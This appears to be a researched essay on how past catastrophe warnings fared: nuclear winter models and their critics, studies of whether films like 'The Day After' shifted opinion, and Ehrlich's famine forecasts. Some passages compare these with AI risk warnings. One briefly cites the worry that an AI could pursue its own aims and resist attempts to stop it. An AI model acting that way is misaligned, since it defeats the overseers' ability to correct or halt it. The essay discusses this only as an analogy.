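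That figure is for a scenario in which international trade stops and each country gives some of its people enough to live on while the rest starve. Survivors waste no food, eat half their livestock in the first year and use half of the crops grown as animal feed for their own food. The calculation leaves out fallout, ultraviolet damage, and shortages of fertiliser, seed and labour, any of which would make things worse. It still leaves many people with enough to eat. The outcome it describes is unprecedented mass death, and very probably the collapse of many states, but not extinction.

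The United States Congress requested the National Academies' independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review committee ran no models and did not link any particular war to a particular outcome. It found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than the world now has. Its own largest scenario used 2,000 warheads. It named fire and emissions among the least certain steps in predicting the effects, because researchers know too little about what modern cities contain, how rubble burns and how much of the smoke rain would remove. At the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases.

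Robock and colleagues quote a line from the report's opening pages about the potential to "alter life on Earth to a degree never seen before", and conclude that severe effects are no longer in question. That conclusion goes further than the committee's. Scientists broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would be disastrous, but not on how much a war would put there. Much of the newer research doesn't address that question. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for example, starts from earlier simulations in which 5 or 150 million tonnes of soot are already in the air.

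A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is now reviewing the whole subject, including fallout, which the American committee had to leave out. The panel will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. It will face the same gap in the evidence until researchers know more about how cities burn. The warning is untested because no war of the kind it describes has taken place.

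### Did Kuwait and Canada refute the models?

Some critics think large fires have already settled the question. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* cites the oil well fires that Iraqi forces set in Kuwait in 1991 and the Canadian wildfires of 2017. It argues that the Kuwaiti smoke did not rise as predicted and that the Canadian smoke disappeared much faster than the models had forecast.

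The critics are right that a prediction about Kuwait failed. In January 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells there might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew through the smoke that spring and published their measurements in *Science* in 1992. Under the plume, the smoke absorbed at least three-quarters of the sunlight, but it was less black than expected, stayed low and did not last long. Hobbs and Radke concluded that its global effects were probably insignificant. Sagan later acknowledged that little of the smoke had reached the stratosphere and that Asia had been spared.

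But Kuwait's burning oil wells were a poor test of what a burning city would do. The hundreds of separate fires were scattered across a desert and did not merge into a firestorm. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. At that rate, the wells would have needed four years to produce the 5 million tonnes assumed for a war between India and Pakistan. In the models, that soot enters the air almost at once. The Kuwait fires still show that large amounts of black smoke do not necessarily rise into the stratosphere, so researchers cannot assume that smoke from a war would.

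The Canadian fires support the theory that sunlight can lift smoke high into the atmosphere, but they also suggest that models can overestimate how long it stays there. Pengfei Yu, Toon and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that sunlight lifted the smoke from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, and that satellites could detect it for more than eight months. Nuclear winter requires this self-lofting. Palladium is right that the smoke did not last as long as expected. Its lifetime was 40% shorter than in a standard model, and Yu's team attributed the difference to chemical reactions that destroyed organic particles.

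How much this matters for nuclear winter depends on what the smoke is made of. Only about 2% of the Canadian smoke was black carbon, the sooty part that absorbs most of the sunlight. Most nuclear winter studies count only black carbon because they already assume the organic part would be destroyed. Burning plastics and fuel oil should also give off more soot than burning trees. But the National Academies committee considered the proportion of soot in smoke from city fires highly uncertain. If the proportion is low, the smoke would absorb less sunlight and rise less.

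### Scientists who were also campaigners

Palladium also says that "activist-scientists" largely invented the models to frighten world leaders, but the work grew out of earlier research. Sagan's group had studied dust in the atmosphere of Mars and then applied what it learned to volcanic eruptions. Some of the scientists did become campaigners, and they began before the main paper was published. Sagan and his colleagues announced their findings at a conference in Washington on 31 October and 1 November 1983, seven weeks before *Science* published TTAPS. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) was among the early critiques to examine this publicity. Nearly 100 scientists had discussed the findings at a meeting in April, so they had received some outside scrutiny before the announcement, but most scientists could not yet read the calculations.

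Sagan wrote that "Apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence" than other claims. He did not always meet that standard. Early estimates suggested that winds might reduce the cooling in the Northern Hemisphere by about 30%, and he told his readers that he was ignoring this "to provide a small margin of safety". He also told them that he was ignoring an effect that might have made the cold last longer. A margin of safety is sensible when designing a bridge, but it makes an estimate less useful for judging what is most likely to happen. In the same article he called for cutting the arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads.

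Paul Ehrlich, who had wrongly predicted famines for the 1970s, was the first author of a companion paper on the biological effects. Palladium calls him a chief organiser of the campaign. The most extreme claim was his paper's conclusion that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* "cannot be excluded". Ehrlich's record is a good reason to examine that conclusion carefully, but he was not an author of the smoke and temperature calculations.

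Their opponents had interests too. Scouras and colleagues describe how officials on all sides used nuclear winter to support what they already believed. Soviet spokesmen cited it against American plans for limited nuclear war, and Reagan cited it in favour of missile defence. In recent years, Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons paid for one study that found serious cooling, while the agency responsible for America's warheads funded the work at both Los Alamos and Livermore. The two laboratories still reached different results, so a study's sponsor is a poor guide to its findings.

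The UN panel also mixes science and advocacy. Tomonaga, a member, told reporters at its launch that he hoped to show "through the power of science, that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. No estimate since 2007 supports that conclusion, and the panel had not yet begun its review. Britain, France and Russia voted against the review, as UNA-UK reported, while 144 countries voted in favour.

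### Is AI more like nuclear winter than nuclear war?

In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack compared AI to nuclear winter. They objected to the Center for AI Safety's statement because it encouraged people to imagine the threat from AI as a sudden, all-or-nothing attack. They thought AI was more likely to do harm as nuclear winter would, by disrupting systems that the whole world depends on. Their examples were disinformation, political polarisation and fabricated media, which were already causing damage.

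Nuclear winter is a useful comparison for AI extinction warnings because nobody would start a war to cause one, many of its victims would live in countries with no say in the war, and scientists recognised the danger only about forty years after the first bomb. The uncertainty also grows with every step from the explosion to the harvest, as it does in any forecast of how AI will change politics or work.

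A nuclear winter would begin with a sudden attack, with cities burning within hours or days and cooling starting within weeks, whereas political polarisation builds up over years and needs no such trigger. Physicists can also state their theory in tonnes of soot and degrees of cooling, and check parts of it against volcanoes and wildfires. Researchers have no comparable unit for lost public trust, and no tested model that links it to societal collapse.

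The likeness is weakest for the AI warning from Yudkowsky and Soares, who worry about a system that would pursue its own aims and resist attempts to stop it. Soot has no aims, does not react when people try to protect themselves from it, and eventually falls out of the sky. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack give good reasons to take slower harms seriously, but those harms could be real whether or not Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

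Their warning also resembles the nuclear winter warning in that much depends on one early step that nobody has observed at full scale. A famine study that assumes 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere is no evidence that a war would put it there. Similarly, a detailed account of how a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone doesn't show that anyone will build one.

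## Did films about nuclear war change minds?

Sagan introduced nuclear winter to most Americans in the Sunday magazine *Parade* on 30 October 1983. On 20 November, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the nearby university town of Lawrence. About 100 million people watched it. Researchers treated the broadcast as a natural experiment, an event they had not arranged but could study by comparing people before and after it, or viewers with non-viewers.

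The film follows doctors, farmers and airmen through the attack, radiation sickness and the breakdown of order. It shows mass death and social collapse rather than extinction, and leaves out nuclear winter. According to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), the film's writer, Edward Hume, used Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* as a source. The makers turned down help from the Defense Department, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war. The director, Nicholas Meyer, said he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head". He was attacking the official claim that Americans could survive a nuclear war. One defence official had said everyone would make it if there were enough shovels to dig shelters.

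Campaigners on both sides expected the film to matter. The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, badly needed help. It had brought hundreds of thousands of people onto the streets of New York in June 1982, but by late 1983 it was past its peak and the Senate had just rejected a freeze resolution (Powell, 2023, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*). Freeze groups obtained advance copies of the film, organised viewing parties and printed discussion guides, while conservatives predicted that it would cause hysteria.

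### What the surveys found

William Adams of George Washington University and his colleagues interviewed 510 Americans by telephone on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, before the film began, and 418 after it ended. They asked about defence spending, a mutual freeze, unilateral disarmament, how likely and how severe a nuclear war would be, and whether ordinary people could do anything about it. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams 1984) reported no significant change on any of these, even after allowing for age, education, sex and party.

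One answer did change, in an unexpected direction. The interviewers asked whether Reagan or Walter Mondale, who was running for the Democratic nomination, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. The share who refused to name either man rose from 47% to 58%. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand surveys, though one odd result is less surprising when researchers ask many questions. In the published version of the study, *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) call the change a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan.

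The survey could easily have missed a small change. On a question like the freeze, samples of this size have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the film could have changed the minds of 3% of its audience, or 3 million people, without the researchers detecting it.

Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who also compared answers from before and after the broadcast, found more change because they asked about other things. The psychologist Susan Fiske summarised their results in a review for the Institute of Medicine, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). According to Fiske, people spent more time thinking about nuclear war after the film and became more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies, their own survival and the chance of rebuilding the country. Some also worried more, and the increases in both thought and worry were greatest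 among less educated viewers. Their views on policy did not change. Fiske gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so it is hard to say how much viewers' ideas about nuclear war changed.

Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) argues that the opinion polls understated the film's influence because they concentrated on government policy. The researchers found substantial changes in how much people thought about nuclear war, how they felt about it and how likely they considered it. People had less hope of surviving a nuclear war and less desire to survive one. They also had less confidence that their own political actions could help prevent one, yet more of them said they intended to take such action, especially if they had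 watched the film.

Many of these changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not watched. The extra attention to nuclear war faded within several weeks, according to Fiske.

Schofield and Pavelchak found that estimates of the likelihood of war had shifted, which conflicts with Adams's finding. The studies' designs may explain the difference, since Adams compared answers given a few hours apart, while Schofield and Pavelchak's two surveys were separated by weeks of news coverage.

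Linden Nelson and Charles Slem gave 370 university students a questionnaire eight days before *The Day After* was shown and again ten days after it, without telling them why. They asked who had seen the film only after the second questionnaire, so the students had no reason to give the answers expected of a viewer. *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"* (Nelson and Slem, 1984) reports that only those who had watched became more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects. Their attitudes to arms control did not change. Nelson and Slem's explanation is that people's views on arms control depend on several other beliefs, such as what the Soviet Union wants and whether nuclear superiority matters, which the film did not address.

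Smaller studies found mostly similar results. Miller and Quarles (1984, *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*) interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 after it. Watching made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern, but they did not rate nuclear war as more important relative to inflation, unemployment or crime. Steyaert (1985, *When Imagination Defies Television*) compared 63 students tested before and after the film with 316 who had not seen it. Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers became somewhat more favourable towards nuclear warfare, a result that most similar studies did not find.

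Fiske cites more than a dozen papers that found no effect on policy preferences. One of them, Cross and Saxe's 1984 study of *The Day After*, surveyed 435 people in the Boston area. The film prompted little action either. ABC's switchboards took about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers, and most of the helplines set up for distressed viewers received few calls. Some people rang anti-nuclear groups, mainly to ask for information.

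The film had little room to win converts to the freeze, because 77% of Americans already supported a mutual one. It also depicted the horror of nuclear war without explaining how to prevent it. A supporter of the freeze could take the film as an argument for fewer weapons, and a supporter of deterrence as an argument for keeping enough of them to frighten Moscow. Overpeck describes a television news programme that interviewed two families on opposite sides of the debate. Both families thought the film was against deterrence, and neither changed its views after watching it.

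Adams ran a similar survey in 1987 around *Amerika*, an ABC series that alarmed liberals much as *The Day After* had alarmed conservatives. It showed Soviet troops occupying the United States under a United Nations flag. The share of his sample who thought the UN was doing a good job was 49% before the series and 50% after, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987).

### What the surveys could not separate

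Viewers chose to watch the film, so they may already have differed from non-viewers. One dissertation, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, found no effect from seeing the film, but found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch it. A survey that only compared viewers with non-viewers afterwards might have attributed this existing sense of control to the film. Studies that questioned the same people twice partly avoid this problem, but viewers may also have been more easily moved than others.

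The publicity is a bigger difficulty. By the time most researchers took their first measurements, the film had been in the news for weeks. Education Week (1983) reported that the National Education Association, a teachers' union, had issued its first "parent advisory" about a television programme, warning that children should not watch alone. *Newsweek* put the film on its cover. People interviewed "before" the film, and people who never watched it, had already heard that it showed something terrible. Comparing viewers with non-viewers can therefore understate the influence of the film and its publicity together. Adams's design avoids confusing the film's effect with that of later news, but it measures only what watching the film added to the effect of the earlier publicity.

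After the film, Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC from his living room to say that nuclear war was unacceptable and that American policy existed to prevent it. A live panel followed, which included Sagan, Henry Kissinger and the conservative columnist William F. Buckley. Anyone questioned the next day, or two weeks later, might have been responding to the film, to Shultz, or to an argument at work. Shultz's appearance might also explain some of the movement in Reagan's favour, if the people Adams interviewed had seen it.

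The film did not reverse the longer trend either. Powell reviewed polls from 1980 to 1995 and found that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when *The Day After* and the idea of nuclear winter appeared. Powell also describes a study of high-school seniors by Diamond and Bachman, which found that worry about nuclear war and despair about it were distinct. Students who worried were more interested in politics, while those who despaired were less interested. Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents seem to have acquired some worry and some despair.

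### Did the film change Reagan's policy?

A commentator wrote in The Spectator's *The day after* that no American film had ever had "any observable political effect". The case that the film of the same name did have one rests mostly on the reaction of one viewer, President Reagan. He watched a tape of it at Camp David on 10 October 1983, nearly six weeks before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy".

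Reagan's diary does not record a change of mind about nuclear war, though popular accounts often say it does. Mental Floss quotes the lines that follow, in which Reagan could not say whether the film would help the "anti-nukes". His own reaction was that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent and to see there is never a nuclear war", which was already his policy. He went ahead with putting Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on such missiles three days after the broadcast. He also wanted faster work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his proposed shield against missiles. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

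Reagan's tone did change soon afterwards. In a speech on 16 January 1984 he spoke of the superpowers' common interests and imagined an ordinary Soviet couple and an ordinary American one sheltering from the rain together. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the best-known case for a sudden change, the political scientist Beth Fischer treated the film as one of several shocks. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September 1983. That autumn the Pentagon briefed Reagan on its plan for nuclear war, and he later wrote that the sequence of events in the briefing resembled the film. In November some Soviet officials appear to have feared that Able Archer, a NATO exercise, was cover for a real attack.

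Other historians doubt that Reagan reversed course at all. Before he saw the film, he had already written to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in April 1981 to propose better relations. In January 1983 he signed a directive that made negotiation one of the aims of his Soviet policy, and in February he met the Soviet ambassador privately. In March, still before seeing the film, he said he wanted to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles also needed a willing Soviet partner, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not take power until 1985. According to Meyer, the story that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting the film for the agreements with Gorbachev is a myth.

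The film probably strengthened Reagan's existing horror of nuclear war, and it may have made the Pentagon's briefing easier to picture. Its admirers claim more than that, but there is no good evidence that it changed a particular decision. Still, a change in one president's mood can alter policy even when millions of other people carry on as before.

### Other films about nuclear war

The BBC made *The War Game*, Peter Watkins's film about a nuclear attack on Kent, but refused to broadcast it in 1965, calling it too horrifying for the medium. It played in cinemas, won an Academy Award and finally reached British television in 1985. For those twenty years most of its viewers had sought it out, so the film is nearly useless as a test of how such films affect the general public.

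The BBC showed *Threads* in September 1984 to an audience of nearly 7 million. The film depicts an attack on Sheffield and follows the survivors for more than a decade, through a nuclear winter and the loss of most of what they knew. Many British people still describe it as the most frightening programme they have ever seen, but there appears to have been no before-and-after survey on the scale of the American ones to show whether it changed what viewers wanted their government to do.

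The best comparison is a 1972 study by Donald Granberg and Norman Faye of *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a short documentary made from Japanese footage of the two bombed cities. Fiske found the results strikingly similar to those for *The Day After*, which used actors. Viewers of the documentary became more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but their views on nuclear policy did not change.

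Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* reached Netflix in October 2025. In the film, a single missile from an unknown country is heading for Chicago, the interceptors fail, and the president has minutes to decide whether to retaliate and against whom. Like *The Day After*, it annoyed the Pentagon, which disputed in an internal memo the film's account of how often missile defences work. No before-and-after study of its audience appears to have been published. Unlike the earlier film, it is about how leaders would make the decision, including the president's sole authority to order a launch. That difference might matter because it gives viewers a specific arrangement to object to.

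### Frightening people about the climate

Researchers found larger differences after *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a Hollywood film in which a shutdown of Atlantic currents freezes the northern hemisphere within days. Anthony Leiserowitz compared 139 Americans who had seen the film with 390 who had not. He found that 83% of viewers were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more willing to act on global warming and to consider it when voting. Leiserowitz controlled for differences in politics and background, but people who were already worried about the climate may still have been more likely to see the film. Only about a tenth of American adults saw it in cinemas, so even if it caused the whole difference, it would have raised the share of Americans who were concerned by only about one percentage point.

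In a British study, *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinemagoers before and after they watched *The Day After Tomorrow*. After the film, viewers were more concerned about climate change and more motivated to act on it, but they thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely than they had before. Many had trouble telling the science from the fiction. A warning too exaggerated to believe may make the real danger seem less likely too.

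The largest experiment on frightening climate messages used text and pictures instead of films. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Random assignment removed the self-selection that affects the film studies. One intervention presented the consequences of climate change in a way meant to provoke negative emotions. It increased willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention did.

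The gloomy message also reduced the effort participants put into a task that helped the climate. They could search pages of numbers for those that met a rule, and the more pages they finished, the more trees an organisation planted. None of the eleven interventions increased the number of trees. Performance on the task depends on patience with a dull exercise as well as concern for the climate, so the result does not prove that gloom discourages people from insulating their homes or joining a campaign. Still, it fits what happened in 1983, when people thought and talked about nuclear war but few of them did anything.

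Fear does not always have this result. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples containing more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they also told people that they could do something about the danger and that it would help. Much of this research concerned matters such as vaccination or smoking, where people can reduce their own risk by acting alone. No individual can reduce the risk of nuclear war that way, and Fiske found that anti-nuclear activists differed from other Americans mainly in thinking about the danger often and in believing that citizens could prevent it.

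### Films and messages about AI

*The AI Doc*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, is the closest AI equivalent so far to *The Day After*. It reached American cinemas in March 2026 and follows Roher, who is about to become a father, as he asks researchers and the heads of AI companies whether their work will end in disaster. Nobody appears to have published a study of how it affected viewers. A study started now would face the same problems as with earlier films, because people who paid to see it may already have differed from those who didn't, and because the surge of attention in September has since exposed non-viewers to the same warning.

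Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested shorter messages in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and disinformation, which worried them more throughout. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing. But the researchers measured concern just after people had read a few headlines, and concern also rose more easily than other responses in 1983.

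A film about AI might change opinions on policy more than the films in the nuclear studies did. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years when *The Day After* was broadcast, and most Americans had already made up their minds about a freeze. Far fewer people have a settled view on whether governments should license AI models or ban superintelligence. Viewers would still need some idea of which policy would reduce the danger, which *The Day After* did not give its audience.

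## Did the predicted famines come?

Paul Ehrlich's unconditional prediction of famine in the 1970s is easier to check than most of the nuclear warnings. Other well-informed people were worried too. C. P. Snow, who had been certain in 1960 that nuclear bombs would soon go off, also warned that population growth would overtake food production, as Kovarik recalls in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (2026). The brothers William and Paul Paddock, described in the review *Threat of Famine* as an agronomist and a retired State Department official, put a date in the title of their book, *Famine 1975!* (1967).

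Both Ehrlich and the Paddocks argued that the populations of poor countries would keep growing fast, that farmers there could not raise output as quickly, and that rich countries had too little surplus grain to make up the difference. They concluded that huge numbers of people would soon starve.

The Paddocks worked out the part about aid in most detail. The statistician Bruce Trumbo, who reviewed their book in *A Matter of Fertility*, set out their argument that wheat was the only food that mattered for famine relief and that only four countries grew enough of it to help. Of these, only the United States had a history of giving wheat away, and it could not feed everyone even if it farmed all its land. It would have to choose whom to feed, and the Paddocks proposed choosing by triage, the practice in military medicine of treating only those whom treatment can save when there are too many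 casualties. They judged that Pakistan should receive food and that India could not be saved. Ehrlich thought there was "no rational choice" but to adopt some form of their plan.

### Forecasts and scenarios

*The Population Bomb* is inconsistent in its famine predictions. The famous opening says flatly that hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s. Later in the book, Ehrlich was still sure of large famines within "the next decade or so" but found their scale hard to guess. A few pages further on, he described a disagreement among experts, in which optimists expected the existing level of misery to last perhaps another two decades and pessimists expected massive famines "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists. Later editions allowed more time, and the version of the opening that Bauch quotes in *The Bomb That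 Never Went Off* reads "In the 1970s and 1980s".

Up to half a billion people starve in even the most optimistic of the book's three scenarios, and Ehrlich challenged readers to write a more optimistic one. The scenarios don't count as failed forecasts, but they do show what he considered realistic.

Some of the failed predictions that people attribute to the book come from elsewhere. Bauch credits Ehrlich with the claim that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980, but Ehrlich was approvingly quoting Raymond Ewell, an American with long experience of India. Kovarik lists the prediction that England would disappear by 2000 among the book's claims, but Ehrlich said this in a speech, where he called it an even-money bet.

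### Population grew about as fast as demographers expected

The population growth that the famine warnings assumed did occur. In 1963 the United Nations projected a world population of 6.1 billion for the year 2000, and in 1968 it raised that to 6.5 billion. The UN now puts the population in 2000 at about 6.2 billion, so the first projection was about 1% too low and the second about 5% too high. EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* notes that growth rates in the 1960s also correctly implied that China alone would have more than a billion people by 2000.

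Ehrlich cannot take much credit for the forecast that the population would reach six billion. The UN's demographers expected this because they assumed that death rates would keep falling. Ehrlich accepted their account of how fast the population was growing but predicted that famine would push death rates up. If he had been right, the UN's projections would have been much too high.

Ehrlich also paid little attention to signs that population growth might slow. Bauch points out that the growth rate peaked in the mid-1960s, just before Ehrlich wrote, and has fallen since. The demographer Dudley Kirk saw the change coming. In its winter 1968 issue, the magazine *Stanford Today* printed Ehrlich's "World Population: A Battle Lost?" and Kirk's "World Population: Hope Ahead". According to Trumbo, Kirk thought he saw trends towards a marked fall in birth rates in some poor countries over the next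 decade.

Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that he came to understand overpopulation emotionally during a taxi ride through a crowded part of Delhi. Smithsonian Magazine's history of the book points out that Delhi in 1966 was far smaller than Paris and was growing mainly because people were moving there. The crowds he saw were evidence of poverty and migration, but they could not show whether India had more people than it could feed.

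### Food supply kept up

In its 2003 study *World Agriculture: Towards 2015/2030*, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimated how many calories were available per person per day.

| Region | Mid-1960s | Mid-1970s | Mid-1980s | Late 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2,358 | 2,435 | 2,655 | 2,803 |
| All developing countries | 2,054 | 2,152 | 2,450 | 2,681 |
| East Asia | 1,957 | 2,105 | 2,559 | 2,921 |
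| South Asia | 2,017 | 1,986 | 2,205 | 2,403 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,058 | 2,079 | 2,057 | 2,195 |

In developing countries as a whole, food supply grew faster than population even in the decade when it was predicted to collapse. The pessimists were closer to the truth about two regions. Food supply per person in South Asia was slightly lower in the mid-1970s than ten years earlier, and in sub-Saharan Africa it did not improve for twenty years. But people in both regions were already poorly fed in 1965, and a roughly unchanged supply does not cause a sudden wave of deaths.

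Both books relied heavily on two bad years. Drought cut India's grain harvest by about a fifth in 1965, and the next harvest was nearly as poor. Ehrlich reported that the world had 2% less food per person in 1966 as a result. He added that the 1967 harvests would probably bring a recovery of 5 or 6%, mostly because of good weather. Trumbo noticed that the Paddocks' graph of food output per person rose and fell without a clear trend until 1965, after which they had drawn a "gratuitous plunging projection".

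One forecast in Ehrlich's book was precise enough to check. Louis Bean thought India's grain harvest of 93 to 95 million tons in 1967–68 was about the maximum, and gave two-to-one odds that it would stay between 88 and 96 million for the next two or three years. India harvested 94 million tonnes in 1968–69, 99.5 million in 1969–70 and 108 million in 1970–71.

### The famines that did happen

For a short time in the 1970s, the pessimists seemed to be right. Harvests failed in several countries in 1972, and grain prices roughly tripled by 1974. The United States had sold most of its surplus, and its food aid fell by more than half when poor countries needed it most. The prediction that aid would fail was therefore partly correct.

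Several famines followed. In Ethiopia, drought struck the province of Wollo while Haile Selassie's government hid how bad the famine was. Time reported an estimated 100,000 deaths there but added that nobody knew for certain, because the country had no reliable population records. Drought also killed people across the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge emptied the cities, forced people to work in the fields and took much of the rice they grew.

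The 1974 famine in Bangladesh is the hardest to reconcile with Ehrlich's argument, because the country was poor, crowded and growing fast but did not run short of food. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) describes how prices soared although food per person had not fallen significantly. Floods led people to expect a shortage, so traders held on to rice and families who could afford it bought extra. Labourers could no longer afford the food in the shops. The United States made the famine worse by withholding food aid because Bangladesh had sold jute sacks to Cuba. The government counted 26,000 deaths, and some researchers estimated as many as 1.5 million.

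Even the high estimates for all the famines of the 1970s add up to about 4 million deaths. If Ehrlich's "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, his number was about fifty times too high.

The longer record also counts against his prediction. In the late nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, famines often killed more than 10 million people in a decade, according to Our World in Data figures that Human Progress quotes in *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*. They did so again in the 1960s, because of the famine that Mao's Great Leap Forward caused in China. The toll has since dropped to between one and two million a decade, although famines killed more than a million people between 2020 and 2023 alone. In *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, the World Peace Foundation found that new famines have continued to break out with surprising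 regularity.

These figures leave out many deaths from hunger. Our World in Data's *Famines and the deaths in them* (2025) explains that the data cover only famines that killed at least 100,000 people. They don't include children who die of ordinary malnutrition in years without a famine. Ehrlich and his wife Anne, a biologist who had helped write the book, used this point in their defence in 2009. They estimated that perhaps 300 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968.

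*The Population Bomb* predicted a sharp increase in starvation on top of ordinary hunger, and a rise in the world death rate. Ehrlich wrote that at least 3.5 million people would starve to death in 1968, and called this "a mere handful" compared with the numbers to come. Another 200 million deaths spread over the 1970s would have added about five deaths a year for every 1,000 people. The world death rate actually fell, from about 12 per 1,000 in 1968 to about 10 in 1980.

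The economist Amartya Sen showed that people starve when they can no longer afford or obtain food, which can happen even in a country that has plenty. Those who predicted famines had wrongly assumed that people starve when a country's harvest is too small for its population. Governments can prevent such starvation. When drought ruined harvests in Maharashtra in western India in 1972 and 1973, the state gave paid work to nearly 5 million people so that they could buy food brought in from elsewhere. One later study estimated 130,000 extra deaths in a state of about 50 million. Our World in Data concludes that crop failure alone now rarely causes a famine with many deaths, and that the usual cause is a war or a government that keeps food from reaching people.

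### Could anyone have foreseen the Green Revolution?

The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice through Asia and Latin America from the mid-1960s. Traditional wheat is tall, and with a lot of fertiliser its ears grow so heavy that they pull the stalks over and the crop rots. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, crossed local wheat with a short Japanese type. The new plants stayed upright and put more of their growth into grain. Many of them were also insensitive to day length, so farmers could grow them far from Mexico. Breeders in the Philippines produced a short rice in 1966. Both crops needed fertiliser and a reliable water supply to do well.

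India became self-sufficient in food sometime in the 1970s, according to Bauch. Ehrlich had written that he had never met anyone familiar with the situation who expected this by 1971, "if ever". India bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The extra 8 million tonnes came to about 14 kilograms per person.

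Ehrlich could not have foreseen the full extent of the Green Revolution, but he knew about the new crops and discussed them at length. He called them the most promising way to reduce the coming famines and wrote that they could at least double yields under the right conditions. He cited an American official, Lester Brown, who reported that farmers had planted 16 million acres with them in 1967–68 and might plant twice as much the next year. In March 1968, two months before Ehrlich's book came out, the head of the American aid agency gave the Green Revolution its name in a speech. Nater (2026), in *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death*, defends him on the ground that he was unable to foresee how successful it would be. Nater was writing for Population Connection, a campaign group that Ehrlich helped to found.

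Ehrlich had reasons to be cautious about the new seeds. Brown himself warned that much land was unsuitable and that farmers lacked credit. William Paddock feared that an unknown disease might wipe out fields planted with a single new variety, and nobody in 1968 could have ruled this out. Ehrlich said it would be wise to accept the more pessimistic estimates until the seeds had proved themselves, but in his prologue he presented the famines as certain. A careful writer might have said that famine was possible and that the new seeds might prevent it. Trumbo made the same criticism of the Paddocks in 1969. He found their fear of disaster plausible, but thought it dangerous to assert categorically that no new development would come in time.

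### Did the warning help to prevent the famines?

The book came too late to have started the Green Revolution. Borlaug had gone to Mexico in 1944, and India had bought its seed two years before the book appeared. Earlier warnings are more likely to have contributed. Kovarik names two bestsellers of 1948, William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet*, as influences on the Ehrlichs. Fears of this kind also helped persuade American foundations to pay for crop research in poor countries. President Johnson, worried about India's dependence on American wheat, released it a little at a time in 1965 and 1966 to press the Indian government to invest in farming and family planning. To that extent, earlier predictions of famine helped prevent what they predicted.

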